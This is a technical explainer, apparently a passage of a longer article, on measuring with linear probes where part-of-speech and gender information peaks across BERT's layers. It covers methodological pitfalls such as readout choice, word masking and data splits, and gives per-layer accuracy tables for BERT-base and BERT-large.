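# Where gender and part-of-speech information peaks across the layers of BERT

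## What it means for a layer of BERT to hold a concept

BERT is a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. It turns text into lists of numbers, one list for each word or piece of a word. It does this in layers, each of which revises the lists from the layer below. Researchers have studied the intermediate lists for years to find out what they can tell from them, such as whether a word is a noun or whether the person in a sentence is a woman. They often summarize the results by saying that a concept "sits in layer N".

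People want to know which layer holds a concept so they can choose which layer to study, monitor or edit. For example, *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* (2020) finds a gender direction in every layer and removes it. *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them* (2022) asks whether particular layers are "in charge of biases".

Whether gender or part of speech "sits in" a given layer of BERT depends on what a layer is, how one measures its contents, what the label "gender" or "part of speech" means, and what "sits in" means. The last two are harder to settle than one might expect.

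### The model and its layers

BERT works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Common words are single tokens, and rarer ones break into pieces. For example, the lower-case version of the model splits "embeddings" into "em", "bed", "ding" and "s". Every input begins with a special classification token, called CLS.

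For each token, BERT adds up three vectors (ordered lists of numbers): one for the token itself, one for its position in the text, and one for which of up to two text segments it is in. The sum is the token's input embedding, or layer 0. BERT-base has 12 layers after that, with 768 numbers per vector and 110 million trainable parameters. BERT-large has 24, with 1,024 numbers per vector and 340 million parameters. A ten-token sentence in BERT-base therefore yields 130 vectors, ten at each of 13 layers counting layer 0, and someone might look for a concept in any of them.

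Above layer 0, the vectors change through attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it as a series of additions. In slightly simplified notation, a layer updates the vector $x_i$ of token $i$ like this:

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j a^h_{ij}\, x_j W^h$$

The index $j$ runs over the tokens of the text and $h$ over the layer's attention heads (12 per layer in BERT-base). Each head has a matrix $W^h$, learned in training. The weights $a^h_{ij}$ are positive, sum to one over $j$, and determine how much token $j$ contributes to the update of token $i$. A small network then processes each token separately, and the layer adds its output too. BERT also rescales the vector after each addition. In BERT, $j$ covers tokens on both sides of token $i$, whereas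 in the left-to-right text generators that Ferrando and colleagues mainly write about, it covers only token $i$ and earlier ones.

Attention is the only way one word's vector can come to reflect another word. Each layer adds to the old vector instead of replacing it, so much of the information carries over from one layer to the next. It would therefore be odd to find a concept in layer 6 and no trace of it in layers 5 and 7.

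Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The main training task picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a mask token, and has BERT predict the originals from the surrounding text. In a second task, BERT predicts whether one passage followed another in the source. The training text had no labels for part of speech or gender. If BERT's vectors reflect either, it is because that information helps with prediction. For example, a word missing after "she took a long" almost has to be a noun.

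The last layer also need not be the best place to look. Devlin and colleagues froze BERT-base's weights and fed its vectors to a separate network that marks the names of people, places and organisations. That network scored 91.0 out of 100 with the input embeddings, 94.9 with the last layer and 95.6 with the second-to-last layer.

### Probes and layer profiles

To compare layers systematically, researchers use probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from a frozen model's vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term for networks that recognise images, and compared probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. Their probe has the simplest useful form,

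$$\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where $h_k$ is the vector at layer $k$, and $W$ and $b$ are the only things that training adjusts. The softmax turns the resulting numbers into a probability for each label. The network itself never changes. The method has outlived the models it started with: *LPASS* (2025), on finding vulnerabilities in software with compressed language models, describes the same arrangement of one probe after each layer.

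In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, for example, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) ran English sentences through BERT-base, took each word's vector at each layer, and trained a separate linear probe per layer to predict the word's part of speech. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-labelled text, the probes were right for 90.0% of words at layer 0, 93.8% at layer 1 and 95.8% at layer 2. Accuracy then rose more slowly to 96.95% at layer 6, and fell slightly to 96.1% at layer 12. This curve of accuracy against layer number is a layer profile, and its peak layer is the one with the highest accuracy, here layer 6.

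Probe accuracy doesn't always peak in the middle layers. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they probed. Those probes predicted the same categories that the network was trained to separate at its last layer. BERT isn't trained to separate nouns from verbs at its last layer, so probe accuracy for part of speech can fall again in the later layers.

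In an image classifier, a rising profile means that the information is in a more usable form, not that there is more of it. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that a layer computed from the layer below cannot contain more information about the input than that layer did. They compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. Both contain the same information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the picture. Liu and colleagues chose a linear probe for a related reason. They wanted to restrict the test to what one can extract *easily*.

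In BERT, the inequality holds for the vectors of all the tokens jointly, but a part-of-speech probe usually gets only one word's vector. That vector can gain information from neighbouring tokens through attention. So when the probe's score rises across layers, the vector may have gained information from context, or the information it already held may have become easier for the probe to use. The score alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

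A probe's score also depends on four things besides the layer, which Belinkov (2021) lists in *Probing Classifiers*: the probe, the model, the data used to train the model, and the labelled data used to train and test the probe. A layer profile holds all four fixed and varies the layer, so "layer 6" in the example means layer 6 of BERT-base, as measured by a linear probe on the Penn Treebank.

### Part of speech

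A word's part of speech is its grammatical class, such as noun, verb, adjective or preposition. Many English words belong to more than one class. For example, "walk" is a verb in "They walk to work" and a noun in "The walk was long".

At layer 0, no probe could tell these two uses apart. "Walk" is the second word in both sentences, so its token, position and segment vectors are the same and add up to the same 768 numbers. Layer 1 is the first layer where "they" or "the" can affect the vector for "walk".

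A probe at layer 0 can be right nine times out of ten because most words have only one part of speech or one that dominates, so the probe can learn the usual tag for each word. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reports nearly the same figure on a different collection of texts, with 89% of tags correct at layer 0. The higher layers can therefore improve part-of-speech accuracy only on the remaining tenth.

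In the phrase "china today blacked out a cnn interview", China Today is a television network. Tenney and colleagues found that their probes labelled "today" a common noun when given only the lower layers, and a proper noun when also given the higher layers. *exBERT* (2019), which presents a tool for browsing BERT's vectors, masks the word "escape" in a sentence, so any information in the vector about the missing word has to come from context. At layer 1, the most similar vectors in a reference collection belonged to punctuation marks and determiners such as "the". Some verbs appeared among the matches at layer 5, and by layer 6 the matches clearly indicated a verb. This example covers only one word in one sentence, so it is weak evidence that layer 6 matters in general.

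### Four things called gender

Annotators broadly agree on what a noun is, but studies of BERT use "gender" for at least four different things. The distinctions below mostly follow *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019), which is about how software works out which words in a text refer to the same person.

In "She is a plumber", the pronoun marks the person as female. Cao and Daumé call this **referential gender**, and it applies only when the text refers to an actual person. It can differ from the person's gender in everyday life, as with a drag performer who is "she" on stage and "he" off it. Words such as "mother", "son" and "Mrs." also convey gender, but it is part of their meaning even when they refer to no particular person, as in "Every son loves his parents".

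A name like "Rebekah" leads a reader to expect a woman without stating that the person is one. Cao and Daumé treat names as a separate cue. In an experiment with human annotators, they could replace first names with initials and leave the pronouns unchanged. A probe trained on names may learn little more than a list of names.

**The stereotype of an occupation.** Many people picture a woman when they hear "My cousin is a librarian". This association comes from social expectation, not from the grammar or the definition of "librarian". In a language model, it comes from the words that appear near "librarian" in the training text.

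In many languages every noun has a **grammatical gender**, a class that determines the form of the words around it. The French word for "table" is feminine, for example, though it has nothing to do with women. English is usually said to have no such classes, so this sense of "gender" comes up only with models of other languages.

Two of these senses can conflict for the same vector. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a BERT model from scratch on Dutch and fitted a linear classifier that separates female from male words. They then checked which side of the dividing line occupations fell on in short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). Occupations fell on the correct side far more often when the sentence matched the stereotype than when it went against it. The vector for "plumber" tended to stay on the male side even though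 the pronoun came three words earlier. Grammatical gender can also interfere with measurement. According to Klein and colleagues, Bartl and colleagues found in 2020 that bias measures made for English mainly pick up the feminine ending of job titles when applied to German.

The architecture alone is enough to make the profiles differ. At layer 0, the vector for "plumber" is the same after "she" as after "he", so a probe on that word cannot recover the pronoun's gender. The gender stereotype attached to "plumber" belongs to the word itself, so it may already be readable at layer 0. The gender associated with a first name may be readable there too, if the probe gets the name's own vector. Two studies of "gender in BERT" can therefore report different peaks without either being wrong.

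### Four meanings of "concentrated in a layer"

Suppose that everyone has settled on the label. The claim that it is concentrated in some layer can still mean four things.

Saying that a layer holds a concept most often means that the concept's label is easiest to read from that layer. That layer is the peak of the layer profile, which is layer 6 in the example from Liu and colleagues.

It can also mean that *most of the improvement happens there*. In the same example the score rises by 7.0 points between layer 0 and the peak, and 3.8 of those points arrive at layer 1. One set of 13 numbers thus supports both "layer 6" and "layer 1". Tenney and colleagues built one of their measures on this idea. They let a probe use all layers from 0 up to $\ell$, and subtracted the score of a probe that stops one layer earlier:

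$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \mathrm{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

The finding that BERT orders linguistic tasks by depth, with part of speech first, rests partly on such gains. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on the model, notes that studies disagree about where part of speech is most prominent and that they used different sets of tasks. The studies also differed in what they measured, which probably accounts for some of the disagreement.

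A third meaning is that *the label occupies few dimensions* in that layer. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes the search for the $k$ numbers, out of BERT's 768, that are most informative about a property. Picking the best 50 one at a time, with a new probe for every candidate at every step, would take more than 37,000 probes. This search can miss a label that lies along a single direction mixing all 768 numbers, though such a label is also compact. For gender, the evidence on compactness is divided. *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* works with one primary direction per layer and reports large reductions in bias after removing it. Klein and colleagues found gender spread over multiple dimensions in their Dutch model, and cite earlier work by Ravfogel and colleagues that put the number of directions in word vectors in the hundreds. These results may be compatible,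 since one direction could carry most of the signal while many others carry enough for a new classifier to detect. Compactness is separate from readability, because a probe can score near-perfectly on a layer where the label is spread across the whole vector.

Finally, the claim can mean that *the model uses the label there*, so that its predictions would change if the information were missing from that layer. Someone who plans to edit the model usually needs to know this, and a probe does not reveal it. Belinkov calls this gap between probe and model a main limitation of the method. The probe is trained after the model, and its success shows a correlation between vectors and labels that the model may or may not use in its later computation. Finding out requires interfering with the model, for instance by erasure, which changes a layer's vectors until a probe can no longer predict the label.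 *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them* instead keeps the model's original weights frozen and learns which blocks of the attention heads to switch off to reduce bias, then tests the remaining bias and the performance on ordinary language tasks. A layer that matters in such an experiment need not be the layer where a probe scores highest.

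## Preparing the data and choosing which vector to read

To make a layer profile, the researcher freezes the model, picks labelled text, chooses a readout (the vector that the probe gets), splits the data, trains one probe per layer with identical settings, and repeats the training with other random seeds. This takes little compute. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, ran about 14,000 probing experiments using a week of computing time on one graphics card. But every step can change the shape of the curve, and the choice of readout can move the peak from one end of the model to the other.

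### The frozen model

Because BERT stays frozen, the researcher can run each text through it once, store the vectors from every layer, and train all the probes on those vectors. If training also changed BERT's weights, a high score might reflect what BERT had learned from the labels, and the curve would no longer describe the original model.

A full profile of BERT-base has 13 points, counting layer 0. A plot with 12 points could start at layer 1, or it could start at layer 0 and leave out the last layer. If a reader guesses wrong, every layer number will be off by one. Definitions of layer 0 also differ. Ács and colleagues include the word's position in the sentence, while Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, use the token's own vector before BERT adds the position. This difference probably matters little for most labels, but leaving out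 layer 0 altogether does matter, because no other layer shows how well a probe can do without any context.

### The labelled text

The first thing to check in a labelled dataset is how common the most common label is. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT-base's last layer for several kinds of label. The probe for named entities (people, places and so on) was right 93.5% of the time, but always guessing the most common label would have scored 86.1%. For 12 broad part-of-speech tags, the probe scored 92.3%, compared with 31.8% for guessing. When labels are as unbalanced as the entity labels, even a probe that only guesses the most common one scores 86%, so accuracy looks high and flat across the layers.

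Some researchers reduce class imbalance in the data itself. Ács and colleagues let no class be more than three times as common as another, which meant dropping some rare labels. Others show the score from guessing as a line on the plot. Lasri and colleagues draw two such lines, one for always guessing the more common label overall and one for guessing each word's more common label. The second is useful when the classes balance overall but most words appear with only one label.

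The text can also reveal the label in ways the researcher didn't intend. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, tested what one word's vector reveals about the other words in sentences like "The lawyer questioned the judge". When the label was whether the subject was singular or plural, they used only past-tense verbs, because a present-tense form such as "questions" or "question" would have revealed the answer without any context. They then ran the same probes on GloVe, an older model that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. GloVe scored at chance on every word except the one the label described, as it should on a clean dataset. If a dataset leaks the label this way, probe accuracy is already high at layer 0 and has little room to rise.

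Randomly wrong labels cap the score at every layer and shrink the differences between layers near the peak. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) left out of their discussion a standard task on whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, because they found so many labelling problems in it.

### One word's vector

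When a label belongs to a word, the obvious choice is to read that word's vector, but BERT splits some words into pieces and produces a vector for each piece. Devlin and colleagues used the first piece's vector for named-entity recognition, and many researchers have followed them.

Ács and colleagues compared nine ways of getting one vector per word from multilingual BERT and a similar model, XLM-RoBERTa, in nine languages. The accuracies below are for layer 6 of multilingual BERT.

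| Label | Words that the model splits | First piece | Last piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech | 14% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Czech part of speech | 53% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Korean part of speech | 76% | 84.8% | 93.6% |
| French gender of nouns | 22% | 88.3% | 96.7% |
| German gender of nouns | 31% | 60.5% | 79.1% |
| Czech gender of adjectives | 53% | 41.5% | 77.1% |

The choice of vector hardly matters for English part of speech, where all nine methods score between 95.5% and 96.0%. For grammatical gender, it can matter more than the choice of layer. The Czech task has three classes, so a score of 41.5% is not far above guessing. This is likely because Czech adjectives show their gender in the ending, which is in the last piece. The first piece's vector can reflect the ending only after attention has moved that information to it.

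This also explains why the gap between the pieces is largest in the lower layers. The difference was most extreme for the case endings of Finnish nouns, where the last piece scored eight times as high as the first in the lower layers. A profile that uses the first piece will therefore start too low and rise for longer, and someone could easily conclude that BERT computes gender in its middle layers when the last piece had that information from the start. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) also reports higher accuracy with the last piece than with an average over the pieces, for two other models on tasks that include gender. Ács and colleagues recommend trying at least three methods, especially outside English.

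The researcher also has to choose which word's vector to read. Klafka and Ettinger probed BERT-base's last layer for the gender of the subject in sentences such as "The waitress betrayed the judge". The probe was almost perfect on the subject noun but only about 75% accurate on every other word, where guessing would give 50%. BERT does spread other information about the subject, since whether it was singular or plural was easy to read from all the words. ELMo, an older language model, did carry the subject's gender strongly on the verb and the words after it. So in BERT, probing the verb for gender measures something quite different from probing the noun. Klafka and Ettinger tested only the last two layers, so their results don't show how accuracy on either word changes across the whole model.

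### Visible and masked words

A researcher can leave the word in the text or replace it with the mask token, as in BERT's training, and read the vector at that position. Both methods are common, so one has to check which a paper used.

Lasri and colleagues compared them for grammatical number (whether a word is singular or plural). They took sentences from Wikipedia, such as "The boy goes to the movies", and trained linear probes on every layer of BERT-base. Their score is the share of the uncertainty about number that the probe removes. For visible nouns and visible verbs, it was close to 100% at every layer, including layer 0. This is expected, because "goes" is singular regardless of the rest of the sentence.

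With the verb masked, the score at layer 0 was zero. The mask token has the same vector whether it hides "go" or "goes", so there is nothing for a probe to find. The score then rose steadily, and by the middle layers the probe removed nearly all the uncertainty. Lasri and colleagues conclude that the masked position acquires its number in the first seven layers. (They also tested whether BERT relies on this information, by removing it.)

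So the same model, label and sentences give either a flat line or a long climb across the layers, depending on whether the word is visible. The flat line means that BERT keeps a property the word itself reveals, while the climb shows where the surrounding words supply it. Visible words are therefore almost no help in finding where BERT uses context to determine number.

In the first few layers, probes separate singular from plural along nearly unrelated directions for visible and masked verbs. From layer 6 on, the two directions are closely aligned. Nouns and verbs don't share a direction, and in the low layers a probe trained on verbs systematically got the grammatical number of nouns wrong. Lasri and colleagues suggest that ambiguous words are one cause. For example, "hit" is singular as a noun but plural as a verb. A single probe trained on both nouns and verbs handled both well, so they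 can be mixed in the training data.

Elazar and colleagues found a similar contrast for part of speech. With visible words, a linear probe for the 12 broad tags scored above 80% at every layer of BERT-base. With masked words, the probe could read the tag accurately only towards the last layers, and even at the last layer it scored 84.4%, compared with 92.3% for visible words. This late peak makes sense because BERT predicts the missing word from its last layer, so information about the kind of word has to be available by then. Part-of-speech information seems to build up later than number information, but the two papers use different texts and scores, so I would not rely on that comparison.

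### A vector for the whole text

Some labels belong to a whole text, such as its topic or the gender of the person it describes. For these labels, researchers usually use either the CLS token's vector or the average of all the token vectors.

Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of averaged token vectors and the CLS vector in *Reading Between the Layers*. They trained linear and two-layer probes on each layer of 25 language models, including BERT, using 13 datasets and averaging results over three random seeds. This gave 617 layer profiles. The best layer was in the first third of the model in 61.1% of runs with averaged token vectors, and in the last third in 66.8% of runs with CLS.

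These two percentages are not fully comparable, because Batra and colleagues used the average only for classifying single texts but used CLS for all four of their kinds of task, including similarity and multiple-choice questions. In a fairer comparison, on classification alone, some layer in the first third came within one percentage point of the best in 83.2% of profiles for the average and 20.6% for CLS. The average still has 36 extra profiles, from models without a CLS readout. Even if all 36 met this criterion, the figure for the rest would be about 78%, so the mix of models doesn't explain the difference. The average also reached a higher best score than CLS in 96% of the matched pairs, by a mean of 8 points.

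The 13 datasets cover subjects such as sentiment, news topics and customers' requests to a bank, all at the level of sentences or longer texts. None is about part of speech or gender, so the percentages don't indicate which layer is best for a noun or a pronoun. But they show how far a peak can move when only the readout changes.

Much of the effect comes from what each vector contains at layer 0. The CLS token has the same input embedding in every text, so a probe trained on it at this layer can do no better than guessing. The average of the token vectors already includes every word, though almost nothing about word order, and a bag of words is often enough to recognise a film review as positive. In "She is a plumber", the average includes "she" at layer 0, while the CLS vector receives information about the pronoun only through attention.

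An average can still hide where the information is. Mohebbi and colleagues looked into this for BERT-base, with probes that read the average of all tokens except CLS. For each token $i$ at layer $l$ they computed

$$\mathrm{Score}(h_i^l) = \frac{\partial y^l}{\partial h_{\mathrm{avg}}^l} \cdot h_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the token's vector, $h_{\mathrm{avg}}^l$ is the average, and $y^l$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A token scores high if its vector points in the direction that makes the probe more confident of the right answer.

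A few tokens carried most of the information for both tasks. The articles "a" and "an" and the word piece "s" indicated whether the object of a sentence was singular or plural, while the pieces "ed" and "s" indicated tense. Accuracy on both tasks stayed above 82% at every layer, but the vectors changed across layers. After the first layers, the "s" of plural nouns and the "s" of present-tense verbs formed two separate clusters.

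Sentence length gave a steeper profile, with the probe's estimate exactly right for 91% of sentences at the first layer and 44% at the last. In the higher layers, the estimate depended mainly on the full stop and on the separator token that BERT puts at the end of a text. Leaving the separator out of the average might change the curve, so it helps to report which special tokens were included.

For word order, by contrast, the probe could properly detect a swap of two neighbouring words only in the upper half of the model, and it relied mostly on the swapped words themselves. When the two halves of a sentence changed places, it relied mostly on the "and" or "but" between them. Because these scores depend on the trained probe, Mohebbi and colleagues retrained their probes on a tenth of the data. The new scores agreed fairly well with the old ones, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.84 depending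 on the task.

If only one token carries the label, a longer text gives that token less weight in the average of the token vectors. In a text of 40 tokens, its weight is one fortieth, so a probe may do badly at a layer where the label is perfectly readable from that token's own vector.

### Splitting the data

The training and test sets must not share words, or the probe can score well by memorising. Suppose the label is the gender of French nouns and "table" appears in both sets. The probe can learn that the vector for "table" means "feminine" without learning anything general about gender. Memorising is easiest at layer 0, where a word's vector barely changes from one sentence to the next. Shared words therefore raise the probe's scores at the lower layers, which makes the profile across layers look flatter or moves its peak to a lower layer.

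Ács and colleagues prevented this in their tests of gender, case and verb form by never using the same target word in both sets. They did not apply the rule to part of speech, where it would be awkward. English has only a handful of articles, for example, so holding some out would leave very little to train on. For part of speech, it is more practical to let words repeat and compare the curve with the score at layer 0, which mostly reflects each word's usual tag.

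Sentences made from templates need particular care when the data is split. Klafka and Ettinger generated 5,000 sentences per task from 100 target words, so each word appears about 50 times. A random split would put almost every word in both the training and test sets. The same would happen with a gender dataset that inserts a short list of first names into fixed sentences.

The test set also has to be large enough to show differences between neighbouring layers. Ács and colleagues had 200 test sentences for each gender task. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, so a two-point rise at one layer could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 sentences, the standard error would be about 0.9 points.

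### Training the probes and repeating the runs

The researcher then trains a separate probe for each layer, using the same architecture and training settings. For example, *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) trains one linear and one nonlinear probe on the target word's vector at each layer. If someone tunes the probe more carefully at some layers than at others, the curve will partly reflect the differences in tuning.

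The same probe settings can affect some layers more than others. The linear probe in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, like many probes, penalizes large weights. If the vectors at one layer are smaller overall, the probe needs larger weights to produce the same output, so the penalty constrains it more at that layer.

Training can also fail. Klafka and Ettinger repeated each run 50 times and excluded the runs that ended at or below chance in settings where the others did well. With a single run per layer, such a failure would look like a sudden dip in the profile, and readers might well mistake it for a property of that layer.

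Three seeds are more common. Over three runs, Ács and colleagues report standard deviations below 0.005 for part of speech and below 0.06 for gender and the other word-form tasks. If those are fractions of 1, as seems likely, a gender score could move by several percentage points between runs. Different seeds usually change only the probe's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Small error bars across seeds can therefore give false confidence, because they don't measure how much the curve would change with another sample of text.

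### What to state with a published profile

Even a detailed paper can leave these settings unclear. One appendix by Batra and colleagues includes the embedding layer and gives the two-layer probe 256 hidden units. Another leaves the embedding layer out and makes the hidden layer half as wide as the input, which would be 384 units for BERT-base. To let others repeat or compare a profile, its authors should state:

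- the exact model, whether the curve includes layer 0, and whether layer 0 includes the position vector
- the dataset, the number of classes, and the score from always guessing the most common one
- the readout: which word and which piece of it, or CLS, or an average and the special tokens in it
- whether the word was visible or masked
- the size of the training and test sets, and whether the same words or names appear in both
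- the type and size of the probe, its training settings, and whether they were the same at every layer
- the number of seeds, the spread between runs, and any runs left out

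## Part of speech: the score of each layer

Liu and colleagues published part-of-speech scores for every layer of BERT-base and BERT-large on two collections of English text, so their tables can serve as a reference curve. They left every word visible and gave the linear probes the vector of each word's last piece. They trained each probe for at most 50 passes over the data, stopping early once the score on held-out text no longer improved. They used the versions of both models that distinguish capital letters, which helps with recognising names.

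### BERT-base

The Penn Treebank text comes mainly from the Wall Street Journal, and the English Web Treebank contains blogs, emails, reviews and similar writing. The table shows the percentage of words that the probe tagged correctly, with each peak in bold.

| Layer | Penn Treebank | English Web Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.99 | 86.77 |
| 1 | 93.80 | 90.58 |
| 2 | 95.76 | 93.72 |
| 3 | 96.08 | 94.30 |
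| 4 | 96.57 | 94.58 |
| 5 | 96.68 | 94.93 |
| 6 | **96.95** | 95.15 |
| 7 | 96.92 | 95.12 |
| 8 | 96.80 | **95.21** |
| 9 | 96.68 | 94.94 |
| 10 | 96.54 | 94.51 |
| 11 | 96.40 | 94.31 |
| 12 | 96.09 | 93.86 |

On both texts, the probes' scores rise steeply up to layer 2, level off and then fall slightly. By layer 2, the probes have made 83% of their total gain on the newspaper text and 82% on the web text. The later fall is 0.9 and 1.4 points, respectively.

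Scores barely change across the middle layers, so the exact peak layer means little. On the Penn Treebank, layers 4 to 10 all score within about 0.4 points of each other, and layers 6 and 7 differ by three words in 10,000. On the web text, layer 8 beats layer 6 by six words in 10,000. The peak differs by two layers between the collections, but another training run could easily reverse differences this small. The table gives one figure per layer and doesn't show how much scores vary between runs.

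Such scores can be erratic, as in the same study's results for the OpenAI transformer, the first GPT model, which has 12 layers like BERT-base. On the web text, its score drops from 89.9% at layer 1 to 85.3% at layer 2 and returns to 89.7% at layer 3. On the Penn Treebank, the scores for the same three layers are within a percentage point of each other. The dip therefore probably comes from the training of one probe, though a reader who saw only the web scores might mistake it for a property of layer 2.

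### Why the curve starts high and then rises

The scores start high because the probe can learn each word's usual tag, and little of this depends on BERT. Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on GloVe, whose vectors don't depend on the sentence, and it tagged 90.5% of the newspaper words and 83.9% of the web words correctly.

From layer 1 on, context resolves the part of speech of many ambiguous words. The error rate on the Penn Treebank falls from 10.0% at layer 0 to 3.1% at the peak, a reduction of about 70%.

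The OpenAI transformer offers some support for this explanation. Its attention reaches only earlier words, so it cannot use the next word to tell the determiner in "That dog barks" from the pronoun in "That is wrong". Its best layers score 93.8% on the Penn Treebank, about three points below BERT-base. Some of that gap may instead come from the training data, because this model trained on about a quarter as much text, all of it in lower case.

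Part of the rise from layer 0 to layer 1 probably comes from combining the pieces of split words, rather than from neighbouring words. When BERT splits a word, the probe at layer 0 gets only the last piece. For "embeddings", that piece is "s", which could end a plural noun or a present-tense verb. At layer 1, attention can bring in the rest of the word. Liu and colleagues did not separate this effect from the effect of context. The effect of splitting is likely to be modest in English, where BERT leaves most words whole, but larger in a language such as Korean.

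Accuracy at the peak layer leaves little room for improvement. The best specialised tagger of the time without a pretrained language model scored 97.96% on the Penn Treebank, one point above a linear probe on a single BERT vector. A probe on a learned mixture of all 13 layers scored 97.02%, 0.07 points above layer 6 alone. The mixture helped more on the web text, adding 0.4 points.

### BERT-large

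BERT-large has twice as many layers, and its curve falls much further at the end. These are its scores at selected layers:

| Layer | Penn Treebank | English Web Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.84 | 86.81 |
| 1 | 92.58 | 89.45 |
| 2 | 94.03 | 91.70 |
| 4 | 95.61 | 93.36 |
| 8 | 96.36 | 94.80 |
| 12 | 96.48 | 95.27 |
| 13 | **96.73** | 95.56 |
| 14 | **96.73** | 95.54 |
| 15 | 96.72 | **95.80** |
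| 16 | 96.67 | 95.62 |
| 18 | 96.38 | 95.45 |
| 20 | 96.10 | 94.96 |
| 21 | 95.38 | 94.05 |
| 22 | 93.88 | 92.30 |
| 23 | 93.02 | 91.90 |
| 24 | 92.60 | 90.84 |

The peaks lie between 54% and 63% of the way up, compared with 50% and 67% for BERT-base. The best layers are therefore at roughly the same relative depth in both models, but their layer numbers differ. The extra layers raise the best score on the web text by 0.6 points and lower it slightly on the Penn Treebank.

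After the peak, BERT-large's score falls by 4.1 points on the newspaper text and 5.0 on the web text, mostly in the last four layers. On the Penn Treebank, layer 24 is level with layer 1. Testing only the last layer would therefore underestimate how much part-of-speech information the model's vectors contain.

Scores for other labels also fall in the later layers. The score for chunking, which means marking the boundaries of short phrases, drops from 93.6 at layer 14 to 83.3 at layer 24. The score for deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing falls less than the scores for grammatical labels, losing under two points after its peak at layer 21.

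### Nouns, verbs and the other classes

An overall accuracy figure can hide opposite trends in different word classes. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) looks at the classes separately, using Dutch text with 16 part-of-speech tags. It probes BERTje, trained only on Dutch, and multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. The probe is nonlinear because it includes a small recurrent network that combines the pieces of a split word.

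De Vries and colleagues had 26 probes, one for each layer of two 13-layer models. All 26 gave the right tag for 85% of the 11,581 test words. All the differences between layers therefore come from the other 1,720 words, and the researchers based their closer analysis on these.

Scores for closed classes (those that rarely gain new words, such as determiners and pronouns) rose over about the first six layers and then mostly held steady. Among the open classes, scores for nouns and names peaked early and stayed fairly stable, while scores for verbs kept improving for longer. Scores for adjectives and adverbs clearly declined in the later layers. The probes also misclassified nouns as adjectives much more often in the upper half of the models than in the lower half.

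In these two models, the drop in scores in the late layers comes mostly from a few open classes. Each class's curve is fairly noisy because the 1,720 words are spread over many tags. De Vries and colleagues left six tags out of their plots because the scores were low and fluctuated at random.

Results for a single word can follow yet another pattern. In "het Duitstalig taalgebied" ("the German-language area"), "Duitstalig" is an adjective. The BERTje probes tagged it correctly in the lowest and highest layers but labelled it a name at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The error is reasonable given the word's meaning, but it occurs in the layers where overall accuracy is highest.

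De Vries and colleagues also trained probes that used all the layers at once and learned how much weight to give each. The weights peaked between layers 5 and 9, always earlier in multilingual BERT than in BERTje. They suggest, without testing it, that multilingual BERT has to start turning general information back into specific word pieces sooner because it has a large vocabulary and covers many languages. The part-of-speech curves were nearly the same for Wikipedia articles and news, so the choice of model mattered more here than the type of text.

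### Models with other training tasks

Not all text encoders peak in the middle layers. Liu and colleagues also probed ELMo, which predicts the next and previous words. For the original version, which has two recurrent layers, accuracy on the Penn Treebank was 93.3% at layer 0, 97.3% at layer 1 and 96.5% at layer 2. Accuracy for a version with six attention-based layers, closer in design to BERT, also peaked at layer 1, at 97.1%.

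ELMo's layer 0 may explain part of this. It builds a single vector for each word from the word's letters, so it can already use endings such as "-ly", and later layers don't have to combine word pieces. That would leave less for the middle layers to add.

*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) offers a comparison closer to BERT, probing BERT-base, XLNet and ELECTRA. XLNet predicts the words of a text in shuffled order, using the words it has already seen. ELECTRA detects which words in a text a second network has replaced.

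Their five tasks did not include part of speech, and the closest was labelling the grammatical relation between two words, such as that between a verb and its object. Their score was compression, the number of bits needed to send the labels without the model's vectors divided by the number needed with them. Higher compression means the label is easier to extract. On this task, compression at each model's best layer was 16.2 for ELECTRA, 15.3 for BERT and 14.1 for XLNet.

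The scores of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA all started low, rose in the middle layers and declined towards the last layer. The high scores were in earlier layers for XLNet than for BERT, and in deeper layers for ELECTRA. Part of speech would likely shift in the same direction, since the other four tasks, including named entities and semantic roles, showed the same ordering of the models. But this isn't enough evidence to give a layer number for part of speech in ELECTRA.

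Further training also changes the profile. Fayyaz and colleagues trained the three models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them again. The linguistic information usually moved towards earlier layers because the last layers lost much of it. The original BERT's profile is therefore a poor guide to a BERT fine-tuned for a particular task.

### The set of labels

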